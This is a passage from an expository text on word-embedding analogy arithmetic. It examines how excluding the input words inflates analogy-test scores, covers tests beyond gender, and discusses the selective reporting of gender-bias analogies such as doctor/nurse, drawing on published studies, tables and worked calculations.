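Linzen wanted to know how much of the offset method's success depends on the offset. If a and a* are close together, as "debug" and "debugging" probably are, the offset between them is short, so b − a + a* lies near b. The method will then tend to return the permitted word nearest to b. If b is "scream", that word may well be "screaming", and the answer will be counted as correct whether or not the offset from "scream" to "screaming" matches the one from "debug" to "debugging".

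Linzen therefore put the questions of the Google analogy test set to several versions of the search:

| Search | Finds the word closest to | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained test | b − a + a* | Yes |
| Offset method | b − a + a* | No |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | b | No |
| Sum without a | b + a* | No |
| Opposite offset | b + a − a* | No |

The nearest-neighbour baseline does not use the offset. The opposite offset is a stranger control because it moves from b in exactly the wrong direction. Linzen also ran 3CosMul, the version that multiplies similarities, and found it slightly better than the offset method, by 0.03 on average.

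Linzen used three sets of skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web text. The sets differed only in the size of the context window used in training, which was two, five or ten words on each side. The main results are for the five-word window.

In the unconstrained test, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases, a* in 5%, and never a, so the search could have answered at most 2% of the questions correctly. With the exclusion rule, the same arithmetic on the same vectors scored 0.60.

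The offset method scored about 0.60, the nearest-neighbour baseline about 0.24, and the sum without *a* about 0.31. The nearest-neighbour baseline doesn't use the example pair, but it still gets about two-fifths as many questions right as the offset method. The rest of the offset method's score is better evidence for the offsets, because the baseline doesn't achieve it without them.

The offset method's accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.90 across categories. It did poorly on currencies and on turning adjectives into adverbs, and well on capitals and comparatives. On plurals, the nearest-neighbour baseline alone scored 0.70, and even the opposite offset scored 0.45. In "apple is to apples as banana is to what?", the opposite offset starts at "banana" and moves away from the plural, but "bananas" can remain the closest permitted word because nothing else is nearly as close to "banana". A high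 score on plurals is therefore weak evidence of a plural direction. The baseline did badly on superlatives, so success there is stronger evidence of a superlative direction.

Comparing against the baseline can also change which vectors look best:

| Context words on each side | Offset method | Lead over nearest-neighbour baseline | Lead over sum without a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
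| 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The vectors with the lowest score have the largest lead, so Linzen argues that they provide the most evidence of consistent offsets.

### Asking the questions backwards

Linzen also reversed every question, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" As with Manning's reversed question, the computed point is the same distance from the expected word in both directions, so reversal would make no difference if the test measured only how well the offsets match.

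Accuracy fell in most categories, by 0.11 on average. The more reversal hurt the offset method in a category, the more it tended to hurt the nearest-neighbour baseline (a correlation of 0.72), as one would expect if a good part of the score depends on which other words lie near the answer.

Reversing the question reduced accuracy most for American cities, from 0.69 to 0.17. Linzen attributes this to many cities sharing a state, which makes the offsets from two particular cities to their states unlikely to be identical. A simpler problem is that the test set has 68 cities but there are only 50 states, so some states have more than one correct answer, and the scoring accepts only one. The fall for common capitals, from 0.90 to 0.53 when the question gave the country and asked for the city, is harder to explain because each country in that category has only one capital. Presumably a capital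 has more similar words that the search could return in its place than a country does. For Iraq, for example, the search returned Mosul instead of Baghdad.

### The same test on other vectors

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, altered the standard programs so that they could return input words, then ran the Google test set on the famous Google News vectors, which Linzen had not used. The offset method's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21, and 3CosMul's from 0.75 to 0.47. Typical wrong answers were "man is to king as woman is to king" and "short is to shorter as new is to new". A preliminary experiment in *Abelian Neural Networks* (Abe, Maehara and Sato, 2021) found almost the same fall for the offset method, from 73.59% to 20.64%.

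Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, did the same for GloVe, using ready-made vectors of different lengths:

| Vectors | Search | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, 300 entries (Nissim and colleagues) | Offset method | 74% | 21% |
| Google News, 300 entries (Nissim and colleagues) | 3CosMul | 75% | 47% |
| GloVe, 50 entries (Schluter) | Offset method | 46% | 30% |
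| GloVe, 100 entries (Schluter) | Offset method | 63% | 33% |
| GloVe, 300 entries (Schluter) | Offset method | 72% | 19% |

Longer GloVe vectors do better when the search excludes the input words, but the longest do worst when it allows them. A researcher choosing a vector length would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the code applies this exclusion, as it does for most published scores. When the GloVe search returned an input word, 99% of the time it was the partner of the expected answer, such as "king" when the expected answer was "queen".

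Accuracy falls in all of these experiments when the input words are allowed, but the size of the fall varies a good deal. In the unconstrained test, accuracy was at most 2% with Linzen's vectors and 21% with the Google News vectors, although skip-gram-style training produced both. The training texts differed, and probably other settings did too, but none of these experiments isolates the cause of the difference.

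The arithmetic also often returns one of its inputs when the analogy uses whole sentences. In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) put words from the Google test set into templates to make sentences such as "I've never been to Thimphu", then looked for the sentence that completes each analogy. When they represented each sentence by the average of its GloVe vectors, accuracy was 82% with the input sentences excluded and 41% with them allowed. With vectors from BERT, an early transformer, it was 65% and 15%. They suspect that in most cases the answer is about equally similar to the two sentences of the example pair, so those similarities nearly cancel and the search returns whatever is most similar to the remaining input sentence, which is that sentence itself.

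### How far the offset has to reach

A short calculation shows exactly what "queen" needs in order to beat "king". Let every vector have length 1, and write s for king + (woman − man). The search prefers "queen" when queen · s is greater than king · s, since dividing both by the length of s changes nothing. Subtracting one from the other gives

(queen − king) · king + (queen − king) · (woman − man) > 0.

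The first term equals queen · king − 1. The squared length of queen − king is 2 − 2(queen · king), so that first term is minus half the squared length. The condition becomes

(woman − man) · (queen − king) > ½ ‖queen − king‖².

The sum starts at "king" and moves by woman − man. Part of that movement is along the line from "king" to "queen", and the rest is perpendicular to it. The result is closer to "queen" than to "king" only if the part along the line goes past the midpoint. The perpendicular part, however large, doesn't affect which of the two words is closer.

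Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) published the same condition in different terms in *Analogies minus analogy test*. In their version, the expected word b* (queen) scores lower than b (king) roughly whenever the dot product of the two offsets is smaller than the cosine distance between b and b* (1 minus their cosine similarity). The conditions match because, for vectors of length 1, that distance equals half the squared length of queen − king.

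The condition also holds for vectors of any length if the search uses ordinary distance in place of cosine similarity. This makes it easy to construct a case in which the offsets are perfectly parallel and "king" still wins:

- man = (1, 0)
- woman = (1, 0.4)
- king = (3, 0)
- queen = (3, 1)

The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0.4) and the one from "king" to "queen" is (0, 1). They point in exactly the same direction. But king − man + woman is (3, 0.4), which is 0.4 from "king" and 0.6 from "queen". Had "woman" been at (1, 0.6), "queen" would have won. (Cosine similarity gives the same winner for the original four points, by 0.991 to 0.982.)

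So a failure in the unconstrained test doesn't prove that there is no gender direction. The offsets could point in exactly the same direction but differ in length. These four points would still satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, because it is about directions.

### The condition applied to the Google News vectors

With real vectors, the analogy could fail because woman − man is too short or because it points the wrong way. Published similarities are enough to tell which is the case for king − man + woman.

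Church gives the similarity of "queen" to "king" in the Google News vectors as 0.65, to "woman" as 0.32 and to "man" as 0.17. The similarity of "man" and "woman" follows from these figures and Thormeyer's two scores, if both scores come from vectors of length 1:

1. The dot product of "queen" with the sum is 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80. Its cosine similarity to the sum is 0.712, so the sum has length 0.80 / 0.712, or about 1.124.
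2. The cosine similarity of "king" to the sum is 0.799, so its dot product with the sum is 0.799 × 1.124, or about 0.898. That dot product is also 1 − king · man + king · woman. "King" is therefore more similar to "man" than to "woman", by about 0.102.
3. The squared length of the sum is 3 − 2(0.102) − 2(man · woman). Setting this equal to 1.124² gives about 0.766 for the similarity of "man" and "woman".

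The offset woman − man then has a length of about 0.68, and queen − king about 0.84. For the sum to pass the midpoint, the cosine between the two offsets would have to exceed 0.84 / (2 × 0.68), or about 0.61. The actual cosine is 0.44, which is the dot product of the offsets (0.32 − 0.17 + 0.102, or about 0.25) divided by the product of their lengths.

For king − man + woman to be closer to "queen" than to "king", the offsets woman − man and queen − king would have to be within about 52 degrees of each other. They are about 64 degrees apart, and adding woman − man to "king" moves it a little over a third of the way toward "queen".

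A cosine of 0.44 between the offsets is lower than the example needs, but higher than chance would suggest. Two directions picked at random in 300 dimensions have a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15 about 99% of the time. This is only a rough yardstick, because word vectors are not spread evenly through their space, but 0.44 is well outside that range. The offsets tend to point in a similar direction, whereas the blackboard version of the arithmetic treats them as identical.

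These numbers are also relevant to a disagreement about why the arithmetic returns input words. Schluter's explanation is that the two words of a pair are often so close that the offset between them is almost zero. Fournier and colleagues reply that this cannot be right, because offsets for the same relation have similar lengths, so the first pair's offset should be long enough to get from b to b*. They also found that offsets in the Google News vectors are about as long as the word vectors.

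The king and queen example supports Fournier and colleagues. The offset has length 0.68, which is far from zero when the word vectors have length 1. If it pointed straight from "king" to "queen", it would cover about 82% of the distance, and the arithmetic would return "queen" by a comfortable margin. The arithmetic fails because most of the offset points in other directions, whereas in the invented example above the only problem was the offset's length.

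The sum is about 37 degrees from "king", in a part of the space where no word is very close and "king" is merely the least distant. In 300 dimensions, almost every direction away from "king" also leads away from all the other words. Abe and colleagues similarly attribute the return of input words partly to the high dimension of the space, which would fit the GloVe results, where the rule made the most difference to the vectors with the most dimensions.

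Lengthening the offset could also put "queen" first. On these figures, multiplying it by about 1.4 would bring "queen" level with "king", and a slightly larger multiple would put it ahead. Nobody would teach the analogy as king + 1.4 × (woman − man), but the idea of a gender direction doesn't imply that the right multiple is 1.

3CosMul also reduces the problem, and the same similarities suggest why it lost less accuracy in the tests by Nissim and colleagues. "King" has a similarity of 1 to itself, but multiplying that by its similarity to "woman" and dividing by its larger similarity to "man" gives a score below 1. "Queen" scores 0.65 × 0.32 / 0.17, or about 1.22, because it is almost twice as similar to "woman" as to "man", which more than makes up for its lower similarity to "king".

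### The fastText figures on a teaching page

*Failing Word Analogies*, a lesson from the chatbot software company Rasa, is one of the few that show the search with input words included. It uses Facebook's fastText word vectors and adds a control that most lessons lack, an offset unrelated to gender. The figures are cosine distances, so smaller means closer.

| Word | From king | From king − man + woman | From king − slow + fast |
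|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0 | 0.271 | 0.207 |
| queen | 0.293 | 0.346 | 0.450 |
| kings | 0.245 | 0.459 | 0.384 |
| prince | 0.350 | 0.607 | 0.488 |

The vector king − man + woman is closer to "queen" (distance 0.346) than king − slow + fast is (0.450), but Rasa comments in its lesson that it seems to be farther away. The mistake matters because Rasa goes on to say that word analogies in general do not hold, while the correct comparison is some evidence that the gender offset does what it should.

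In these figures, "king" is the closest word in all three columns. "Queen" is closer to "king" than to king − man + woman, so subtracting "man" and adding "woman" moves the vector farther from "queen".

But both offsets move the point away from nearly everything, and the gender offset does so more unevenly. It adds only 0.053 to the distance from "queen" but 0.257 to the distance from "prince". The speed offset adds similar amounts, 0.157 for "queen" and 0.138 for "prince". The gap between the point's distances from "queen" and "king" starts at 0.293 and shrinks to 0.074 with the gender offset, but only to 0.243 with the speed offset.

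The offset changes the answer even when the input words are excluded. The nearest permitted word to "king" is "kings". Adding fast − slow leaves the answer as "kings", but adding woman − man changes it to "queen". So in these vectors, the offset method answers the famous question correctly, while the nearest-neighbour baseline doesn't. One question and one control can't establish much about word vectors in general, but they show that "queen" doesn't appear here only because it is the closest word to "king".

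### Whether the rule is legitimate

Linzen accepts the usual defence of the exclusion rule, which is that people follow it too. Nobody answers "king" when asked what is to "king" as "woman" is to "man". Linzen also accepts that the rule probably makes a program better at analogies, but objects to researchers treating the program's score as evidence about how the vectors are arranged. The rule is part of the solver, so when it removes a wrong answer, that step isn't evidence about the vectors.

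Schluter goes further, arguing that vectors that truly did well on the test would not need the rule excluding the input words. That standard is too demanding, because the invented example with exactly parallel offsets would fail it, as would any real relation whose offsets agree in direction but vary enough in length. The usual search can be too lenient a test of whether directions carry meaning, but the unconstrained search can be too strict.

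Excluding the input words can be defended on grounds other than convention. The rule removes only three words from a vocabulary that may have hundreds of thousands, so the right answer still has to beat all the others, and luck could not produce a score of 0.74. But many of the others are not serious competitors. Once "banana" is excluded, for example, "bananas" has little to beat. The nearest-neighbour baseline measures how often this happens, so Linzen recommends reporting it beside every analogy score.

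Fournier and colleagues, following Levy and Goldberg, point out that if gender is the main difference between "king" and "queen", the two words ought to be close in every other respect. A relation on which the baseline does well may therefore still have consistent offsets. The analogy test can't show this, and Fournier and colleagues would replace it with direct comparisons of the offsets.

The comparison with how people answer is also limited, because people sometimes answer with a word from the question. "Apple is to apples as deer is to what?" has the answer "deer", and "do is to did as split is to what?" has the answer "split". Abe and colleagues point out that the rule makes both questions impossible to answer correctly, and Nissim and colleagues add the example of Singapore, which is its own capital. A person excludes "king" because it is wrong and would not exclude "deer", but the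 program excludes both words whether or not they are correct.

No question in the Google analogy test set has one of its input words as the answer, so excluding those words can raise a score on that test but never lower it. This is a reason to keep the rule in a tool that suggests analogies, and "queen" is a good suggestion. It does not justify telling a class that king − man + woman is closest to "queen", which is false in the Google News vectors.

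Excluding the input words remains standard in research. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared word2vec and GloVe with vectors from large language models, including LLaMA 3, on analogy questions. They state that they excluded the three input words. They compare five ways of answering the questions but do not include the nearest-neighbour baseline.

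## How the method fares on relations other than gender

The king and queen example illustrates only one relation between words, gender. A learner who has seen it may reasonably expect the same arithmetic to lead from "happy" to "happiness" or from "car" to "engine". The Google analogy test set is a poor way to check this because so many of its questions are about capitals, cities and word endings.

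### A test with forty relations

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 40 relations, ten of each of four types, with 50 word pairs for each relation. Matching every pair with every other pair in the same relation, in both orders, gives 40 × 50 × 49 = 98,000 questions. Gender is just one of the 40 relations. (Researchers have since reused the BATS pairs to study large language models.)

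Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, ran the offset method on BATS with and without the exclusion rule. These are their results for GloVe vectors with 300 entries:

| Type of relation | Example pairs | Input words excluded | Input words allowed | Input words allowed, expected word in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | student : students, strong : stronger | 59.5% | 10.5% | 72.2% |
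| Encyclopedic | Athens : Greece, dog : bark, actor : actress | 26.3% | 10.8% | 36.7% |
| Lexicographic | car : engine, up : down, sofa : couch | 10.2% | 2.1% | 16.7% |
| Derivations | mad : madness, bake : baker | 8.2% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% | 34.0% |

(The main text of the paper gives three of the figures in the first column of results as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%. These are fractions with percent signs added by mistake, and the appendix has the correct percentages.)

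For inflections, the expected word seldom comes first when the input words are allowed, but it is among the top three 72.2% of the time (last column), so it is often just behind an input word. For derivations, it is among the top three only about one time in ten, so the search usually lands too far from the answer for excluding the input words to help.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Rogers and colleagues also sorted the questions by the similarity of b to the expected answer, b*. With the Google News vectors, the method got 78% of questions right at similarities of 0.7 to 0.8, 27% at 0.5 to 0.6, and 2% at 0.3 to 0.4. More than half of the questions fall below 0.5, and by their figures the method answered only about 3% of those correctly. "King" and "queen" have a similarity of 0.65, which is higher than that of most pairs in BATS and in a band where the method got 58% right.

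Rogers and colleagues conclude that no set of vectors could do well on every relation, because a word can take part in hundreds of relations and can't be close to its partners in all of them. On this view, a high score on an analogy test mainly shows that the vectors happen to put the test's chosen partners near each other.

The correlation doesn't prove that distance causes the failures. The forms of a single word, such as "strong" and "stronger", are close together, but they may also differ in a more regular way than "car" and "engine" do. Separating the two explanations requires measuring the offsets directly.

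### Questions that the method cannot answer

Unlike the Google test set, BATS contains some questions whose answer is one of the input words. For example, the exclusion rule bars the right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" because "white" is already in the question. The same problem affects questions about countries that share a language, and about animals whose young or shelters have the same name.

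Rogers and colleagues noticed this from a dip in their results. With the Google News vectors, accuracy was 64.5% when the similarity of a* to b* was between 0.8 and 0.9, but only 12.5% when it was above 0.9. Many questions in that highest band have the same word for a* and b*, so the search could not return the right answer. The band holds only 0.4% of the questions, so it has little effect on the total score.

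Allowing the input words as answers would make "white" available, but the analogy still could not be exact, because the offsets white − snow and white − sugar are equal only if "snow" and "sugar" have the same vector. Opposites have a similar problem. If the same offset led from "up" to "down" and from "down" to "up", adding it twice would return to the starting word, so the offset would have to be zero. No training method can produce exact parallelograms for relations like these without giving different words the same vector.

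Other questions have too many answers. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to what?" People might reasonably answer "den", "savanna" or "zoo". BATS accepts several answers to some questions, but no list could include every reasonable answer. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, likewise object that the standard test relies on assumptions about analogies that often don't hold.

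### Gender as the exception

Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, combined BATS with three other test sets, for a total of 152,251 questions in 147 categories. Like Linzen, they wanted to know how much the offset adds to similarity alone. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the expected word's rank, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5.

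The baseline is the better of two ranks for the expected word, one among the neighbours of b and the other among the neighbours of a*. It is harder to beat than Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline because it uses the answer to choose the more favourable list.

The offset method's average gain over this baseline was 0.420 for names of places and people, 0.345 for inflections and 0.106 for derivations. For the remaining 95 categories, which cover the meanings of ordinary words, the average gain was zero. Male–female pairs were the exception, with gains of 0.316 in the Google set's gender category and 0.240 in the BATS one. Finley and colleagues point out that the classic example comes from the only kind of lexical relation on which the method clearly worked.

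Finley and colleagues suspect that English pronouns are the reason, though they did not test this. A text about a queen will soon use "she" or "her", so a few very common words account for much of the difference between the contexts of "king" and "queen". The same words help to separate "man" from "woman". No comparable set of words marks the relation between "car" and "engine". The explanation fits Levy and Goldberg's finding that female pronouns were among the most frequent contexts shared by "woman" and "queen".

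Even for gender, the results depend a good deal on which word pairs are tested. The expected word's average score was 0.933 on the Google set's pairs but 0.557 on the BATS pairs.

Church listed the ten best answers to king − man + woman in the Google News vectors: queen, monarch, princess, crown prince, prince, kings, queen consort, queens, sultan and monarchy. Church counted two feminine singular words, but there are three, because the table mislabels "queen consort" as masculine. All ten words are about royalty, but the masculine "crown prince" and "prince" rank above "queen consort".

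Adding woman − man moves all four of the words for women up the list, but it doesn't separate the royal women from the royal men. If the ten words were ranked by their similarity to "king" alone, "kings" would be first and "princess" seventh. With the offset, "princess" is third and "kings" is sixth.

Church also tried the method on 190 questions adapted from the SAT, an American college entrance test, such as "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to hypocrisy". The method got 1% of these right, compared with 85% of the Google set's gender questions. But the comparison is harsh, because the original SAT questions were multiple choice, while Church's program had to pick the last word of each analogy from a vocabulary of 300,000, and few people would come up with "hypocrisy" without seeing the options.

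### One example pair or many

The offset between two words includes not only the relation being tested but also any other differences between them. Rogers and colleagues show this with "marry", for which the expected answer is "remarry". They tried ten example pairs of a verb and its "re-" form. The pair "apply : reapply" gave the right answer, but "tell : retell" gave "betrothed", "engage : reengage" gave "eloped", and "appear : reappear" gave "marries". The distance between "marry" and "remarry" is the same in every case, so it can't explain why one pair worked and the others didn't. Some of the margins were tiny. With "invest : reinvest", the similarity to the computed point was 0.59 for "marries" and 0.57 for "remarry".

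Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, reasoned that using many pairs should reduce the effect of quirks in individual words, such as "queen" also being the name of a band. For each relation, they held back two of the 50 pairs as questions and used the other 48 as examples in two ways.

The simpler method averages the offsets of all 48 pairs and adds that average to b, the vector of the query word. The researchers who proposed it believed that nobody had tried this before, though Mikolov and colleagues had averaged ten pairs in 2013.

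The other way dispenses with the offset. To find the capital of France, a program first learns to recognise capitals, using the capitals in the example pairs as positive cases, and countries and random words as negative ones. It then gives every word x in the vocabulary the score

P(x is a capital) × cos(x, France),

and returns the word with the highest score. For the king question, this amounts to asking which word for a woman is closest to "king". The program estimates the probability by logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for sorting items into two classes.

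Drozd and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on about five billion words of text, and got these results on BATS:

| Type of relation | One offset | Average offset | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Derivations | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

With the same vectors, the classifier gave four times as many correct answers to derivation questions as a single offset did. This supports Yang's point that a low score can reflect the method's limits more than the vectors', which is a problem for anyone who ranks sets of vectors by their analogy scores.

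The result doesn't show that the arithmetic works. The classifier learned from 48 examples instead of one, but the average offset used the same 48 and reached only 15.2% on derivations. A shortage of examples therefore explains little of the offset method's failure there.

Logistic regression multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the weights define a direction in the space. Its success with derivations suggests that nouns such as "madness" share a direction that helps to distinguish them from other words. This does not show that a fixed step in that direction leads from "mad" to "madness", because the classifier's score relies on similarity to "mad" to pick out the right noun from the rest of the class.

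The classifier also makes the exclusion rule almost unnecessary. When Rogers and colleagues ran it on BATS with GloVe vectors, it scored 44.3% with the input words excluded and 44.7% with them allowed. A classifier trained to recognise words for women gives "king" a low probability, even though no word is closer to "king" than "king" itself.

The classifier still does much better when b and b* are close, and it gains little on lexicographic relations. Drozd and colleagues explain that synonyms don't form a class. The second words in the pairs "car : automobile" and "loyal : faithful" share no category, whereas Paris and Tokyo are both capitals.

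### Comparing the offsets without a search

All of these tests end with a search for a word. Fournier and colleagues instead measured the offsets directly. Their first measure, the offset concentration score, is the average cosine between the offsets of every two word pairs in a relation. It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and was 0 for pairs of words drawn at random.

A high score could still mislead. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, whether or not it leads to the right capital. An invented example in two dimensions shows how badly this can go wrong:

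- France = (0, 0)
- China = (0, 1)
- Paris = (10, 1)
- Beijing = (10, 0)

The offset from France to Paris is (10, 1) and the one from China to Beijing is (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so they are nearly parallel. But the offsets for the wrong pairings, France to Beijing and China to Paris, are exactly parallel, since both are (10, 0). The space separates countries from capitals perfectly but does not encode which capital belongs to which country.

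The second measure, the pairing consistency score, tests for this by shuffling the pairs:

1. Compute the cosine between every two offsets of the true pairs.
2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words, so that France might go with Beijing, and compute the cosines again.
3. Find the probability that a cosine picked at random from the true pairs is higher than one picked from the shuffled pairs.
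4. Repeat this for 50 shuffles and take the average.

A score of 0.5 means that the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means that every true cosine beats every shuffled one. With the Google News vectors, the results on BATS were:

| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
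| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections pass clearly, and derivations do fairly well. The encyclopedic relations have more nearly parallel offsets than the derivations do, but most of that parallelism remains when the pairs are shuffled. When Fournier and colleagues joined the first words of one encyclopedic relation to the second words of another, the average cosine rose to 0.260, higher than for the real pairs. The offset method's advantage on encyclopedic relations over derivations probably comes in good part from the grouping of words into classes.

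Inflections are the strongest case for the arithmetic. The words in each pair are close together, which makes the search easier, but the offsets also agree across pairs, and shuffling the pairs destroys that agreement. This is evidence of a real regularity that doesn't depend on the exclusion rule or on a lack of competing words.

Fournier and colleagues give these scores only for the four types, not for individual relations, so gender and capitals could each score well above the average for encyclopedic relations. The famous example is again better than a typical one, since the cosine between woman − man and queen − king, calculated earlier for the same vectors, is about 0.44, which is higher than the average for any of the four types.

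The new measure also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built from a general-knowledge database as well as text, got only 36.0% of the inflection questions right by the offset method, compared with 68.6% for the Google News vectors. Yet its pairing consistency for inflections was 0.924, the highest of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared. Lexicographic relations scored close to chance in all six, between 0.508 and 0.552.

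### Where people depart from the parallelogram

Rumelhart and Abrahamson's experiments with analogies about mammals suggested that people's analogies follow the parallelogram. Peterson and colleagues tested this on a much wider range of relations, using word2vec and GloVe vectors instead of a map based on people's judgements.

The researchers first asked people to complete analogies in their own words, and collected about 30 responses to each question. On average, only about half of the people gave the most popular answer, which makes the usual practice of marking one answer as correct seem rather artificial. The researchers then ranked the vocabulary by closeness to the parallelogram's fourth corner and, separately, by similarity to b alone. When the two methods gave a human response different ranks, similarity alone ranked it higher 53.9% of the time with word2vec and 56.8% with GloVe.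 The parallelogram was slightly better at predicting the most popular answer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on simple association because it takes less effort. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked people directly to rate how similar two relationships were, from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with the cosine between the offsets. The ratings and cosines agreed best for people and their tools, such as "farmer : tractor". The cosine failed to predict the ratings for synonyms and contrasts.

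Two further experiments tested for patterns in human judgement that no fixed set of offsets could reproduce. The cosine between two offsets is the same whichever comes first, but people's ratings sometimes depended on the order. They rated the similarity of "angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" at 4.76, and the same pairs in reverse order at 2.36. Peterson and colleagues suggest that people shown the first order think of what angry or exhausted people don't want to do, whereas people shown the second think of running causing exhaustion, which has no parallel in smiling and anger. Order had a statistically significant effect in 75 of 500 such comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25.

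The other experiment used sets of three pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". On average, people rated the analogy between the first two pairs 5.55 out of 7, and the analogy between the last two 6.35. In any ordinary space, if the first pair is close to the second and the second is close to the third, the first and third can't be very far apart. Yet people rated the analogy between those two at only 2.45.

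To quantify "very far", Peterson and colleagues assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, as the psychologist Roger Shepard had proposed. Under this assumption, adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two good analogies score about 0.76 and 0.89, so the third should score at least 0.76 × 0.89, or about 0.68, but it scores 0.24. Nine of the 12 sets fell below the minimum by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers had designed them to do so, so the proportion doesn't show how common such cases are.

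The middle pair, "mother" and "baby", causes the trouble because it fits two relations. A mother cares for her baby, as a nurse cares for a patient, and a baby grows into an adult, as a tadpole grows into a frog. People can attend to either relation, but static vectors give the pair a single offset that has to represent both. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether vectors that change with context would do better.

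## Doctor, nurse and the selective reporting of analogies

Questions about capitals and plurals have right answers, so anyone can score them. In 2016, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues at Boston University and Microsoft Research used the same arithmetic as evidence that word vectors pick up prejudices from the text they learn from. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* reported that the Google News vectors complete the analogy in its title with "homemaker", and that they complete "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

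Analogies like these soon appeared in other research papers and in an article in *Nature*. But when a question has no right answer, researchers have much freedom in choosing which question to ask, which returned words to report, and how to set up the search.

### Searching for pairs

Most of the analogies in the 2016 paper came from a new kind of search. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only the words "she" and "he", and the program looked for pairs of words x and y such that she is to x as he is to y. It gave each pair the score

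S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The formula compares only the directions of the two offsets, and the limit δ keeps the two words related. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that without this limit, the best "she" partner for almost any word would be "her", because the main difference between "her" and a random word is that "her" is more feminine. They set δ to 1, which for vectors of length 1 admits pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

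Ten American crowd workers assessed each of the 150 best pairs. At least five of the ten judged 72 pairs to be appropriate to gender, such as queen–king and convent–monastery, and 29 to reflect a stereotype, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. At least 49 pairs were in neither group.

This procedure is better than asking one suggestive question. Starting from two words leaves less room for the researcher's expectations, the judges were outsiders, and readers can assess the rate of 29 out of 150. However, the formula cannot show that a word is neutral, because a word paired with itself has an offset of zero and scores 0. The search can therefore match "surgeon" with "nurse" but never with "surgeon".

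According to Nissim and colleagues, the analogy in the title came from the ordinary offset method. The pair search could not have produced it, because Bolukbasi and colleagues limited that search to the 50,000 most frequent vocabulary entries, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

### When "doctor" is not an allowed answer

What would an unbiased set of vectors return for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" Nissim and colleagues argue that the answer should be "doctor", which the exclusion rule makes impossible. They altered the programs to allow it:

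| Question | Offset method, usual rule | Offset method, input words allowed | Pair formula, original restrictions | Pair formula, restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

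3CosMul gave the same answers as the offset method. The pair formula still doesn't return "doctor" in the last column, because pairing "doctor" with itself scores 0 even when the program allows it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues disclose in an appendix that the standard search excludes the input word, because it would otherwise often be the closest. Nissim and colleagues object to treating a program's failure to return "doctor" as evidence of bias when the program cannot return that word.

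But getting "doctor" when the input words are allowed doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. The same search returns "king" for king − man + woman, and nobody takes that as evidence that the vectors contain no gender difference between "king" and "queen". This search usually returns b, and could do so even if the vectors strongly associated doctors with men. The top answer is therefore poor evidence either for or against bias.

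Longer lists are more informative. In an early draft, Nissim and colleagues printed the ten best answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and to the same question with "man" and "woman" swapped. Both lists begin with "doctor". The list for women continues with gynecologist, nurse, doctors, physician, pediatrician, nurse practitioner, obstetrician, "ob gyn" and midwife. The list for men continues with physician, doctors, surgeon, dentist, cardiologist, neurologist, neurosurgeon, urologist and capitalized "Doctor".

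Both searches start from the same word and apply the gender offset in opposite directions, so the difference between the lists comes from that offset. Some of the difference may reflect the patients' sex, as with gynecologists and urologists, but that doesn't explain why nurses appear only on one list and neurosurgeons only on the other. Reporting both lists shows more about the vectors than reporting only "nurse" or only "doctor".

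### Choosing the settings

The pair formula has two settings that the researcher must choose, the size of the vocabulary and the distance limit δ. Nissim and colleagues varied both for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?":

| Limit δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words or full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
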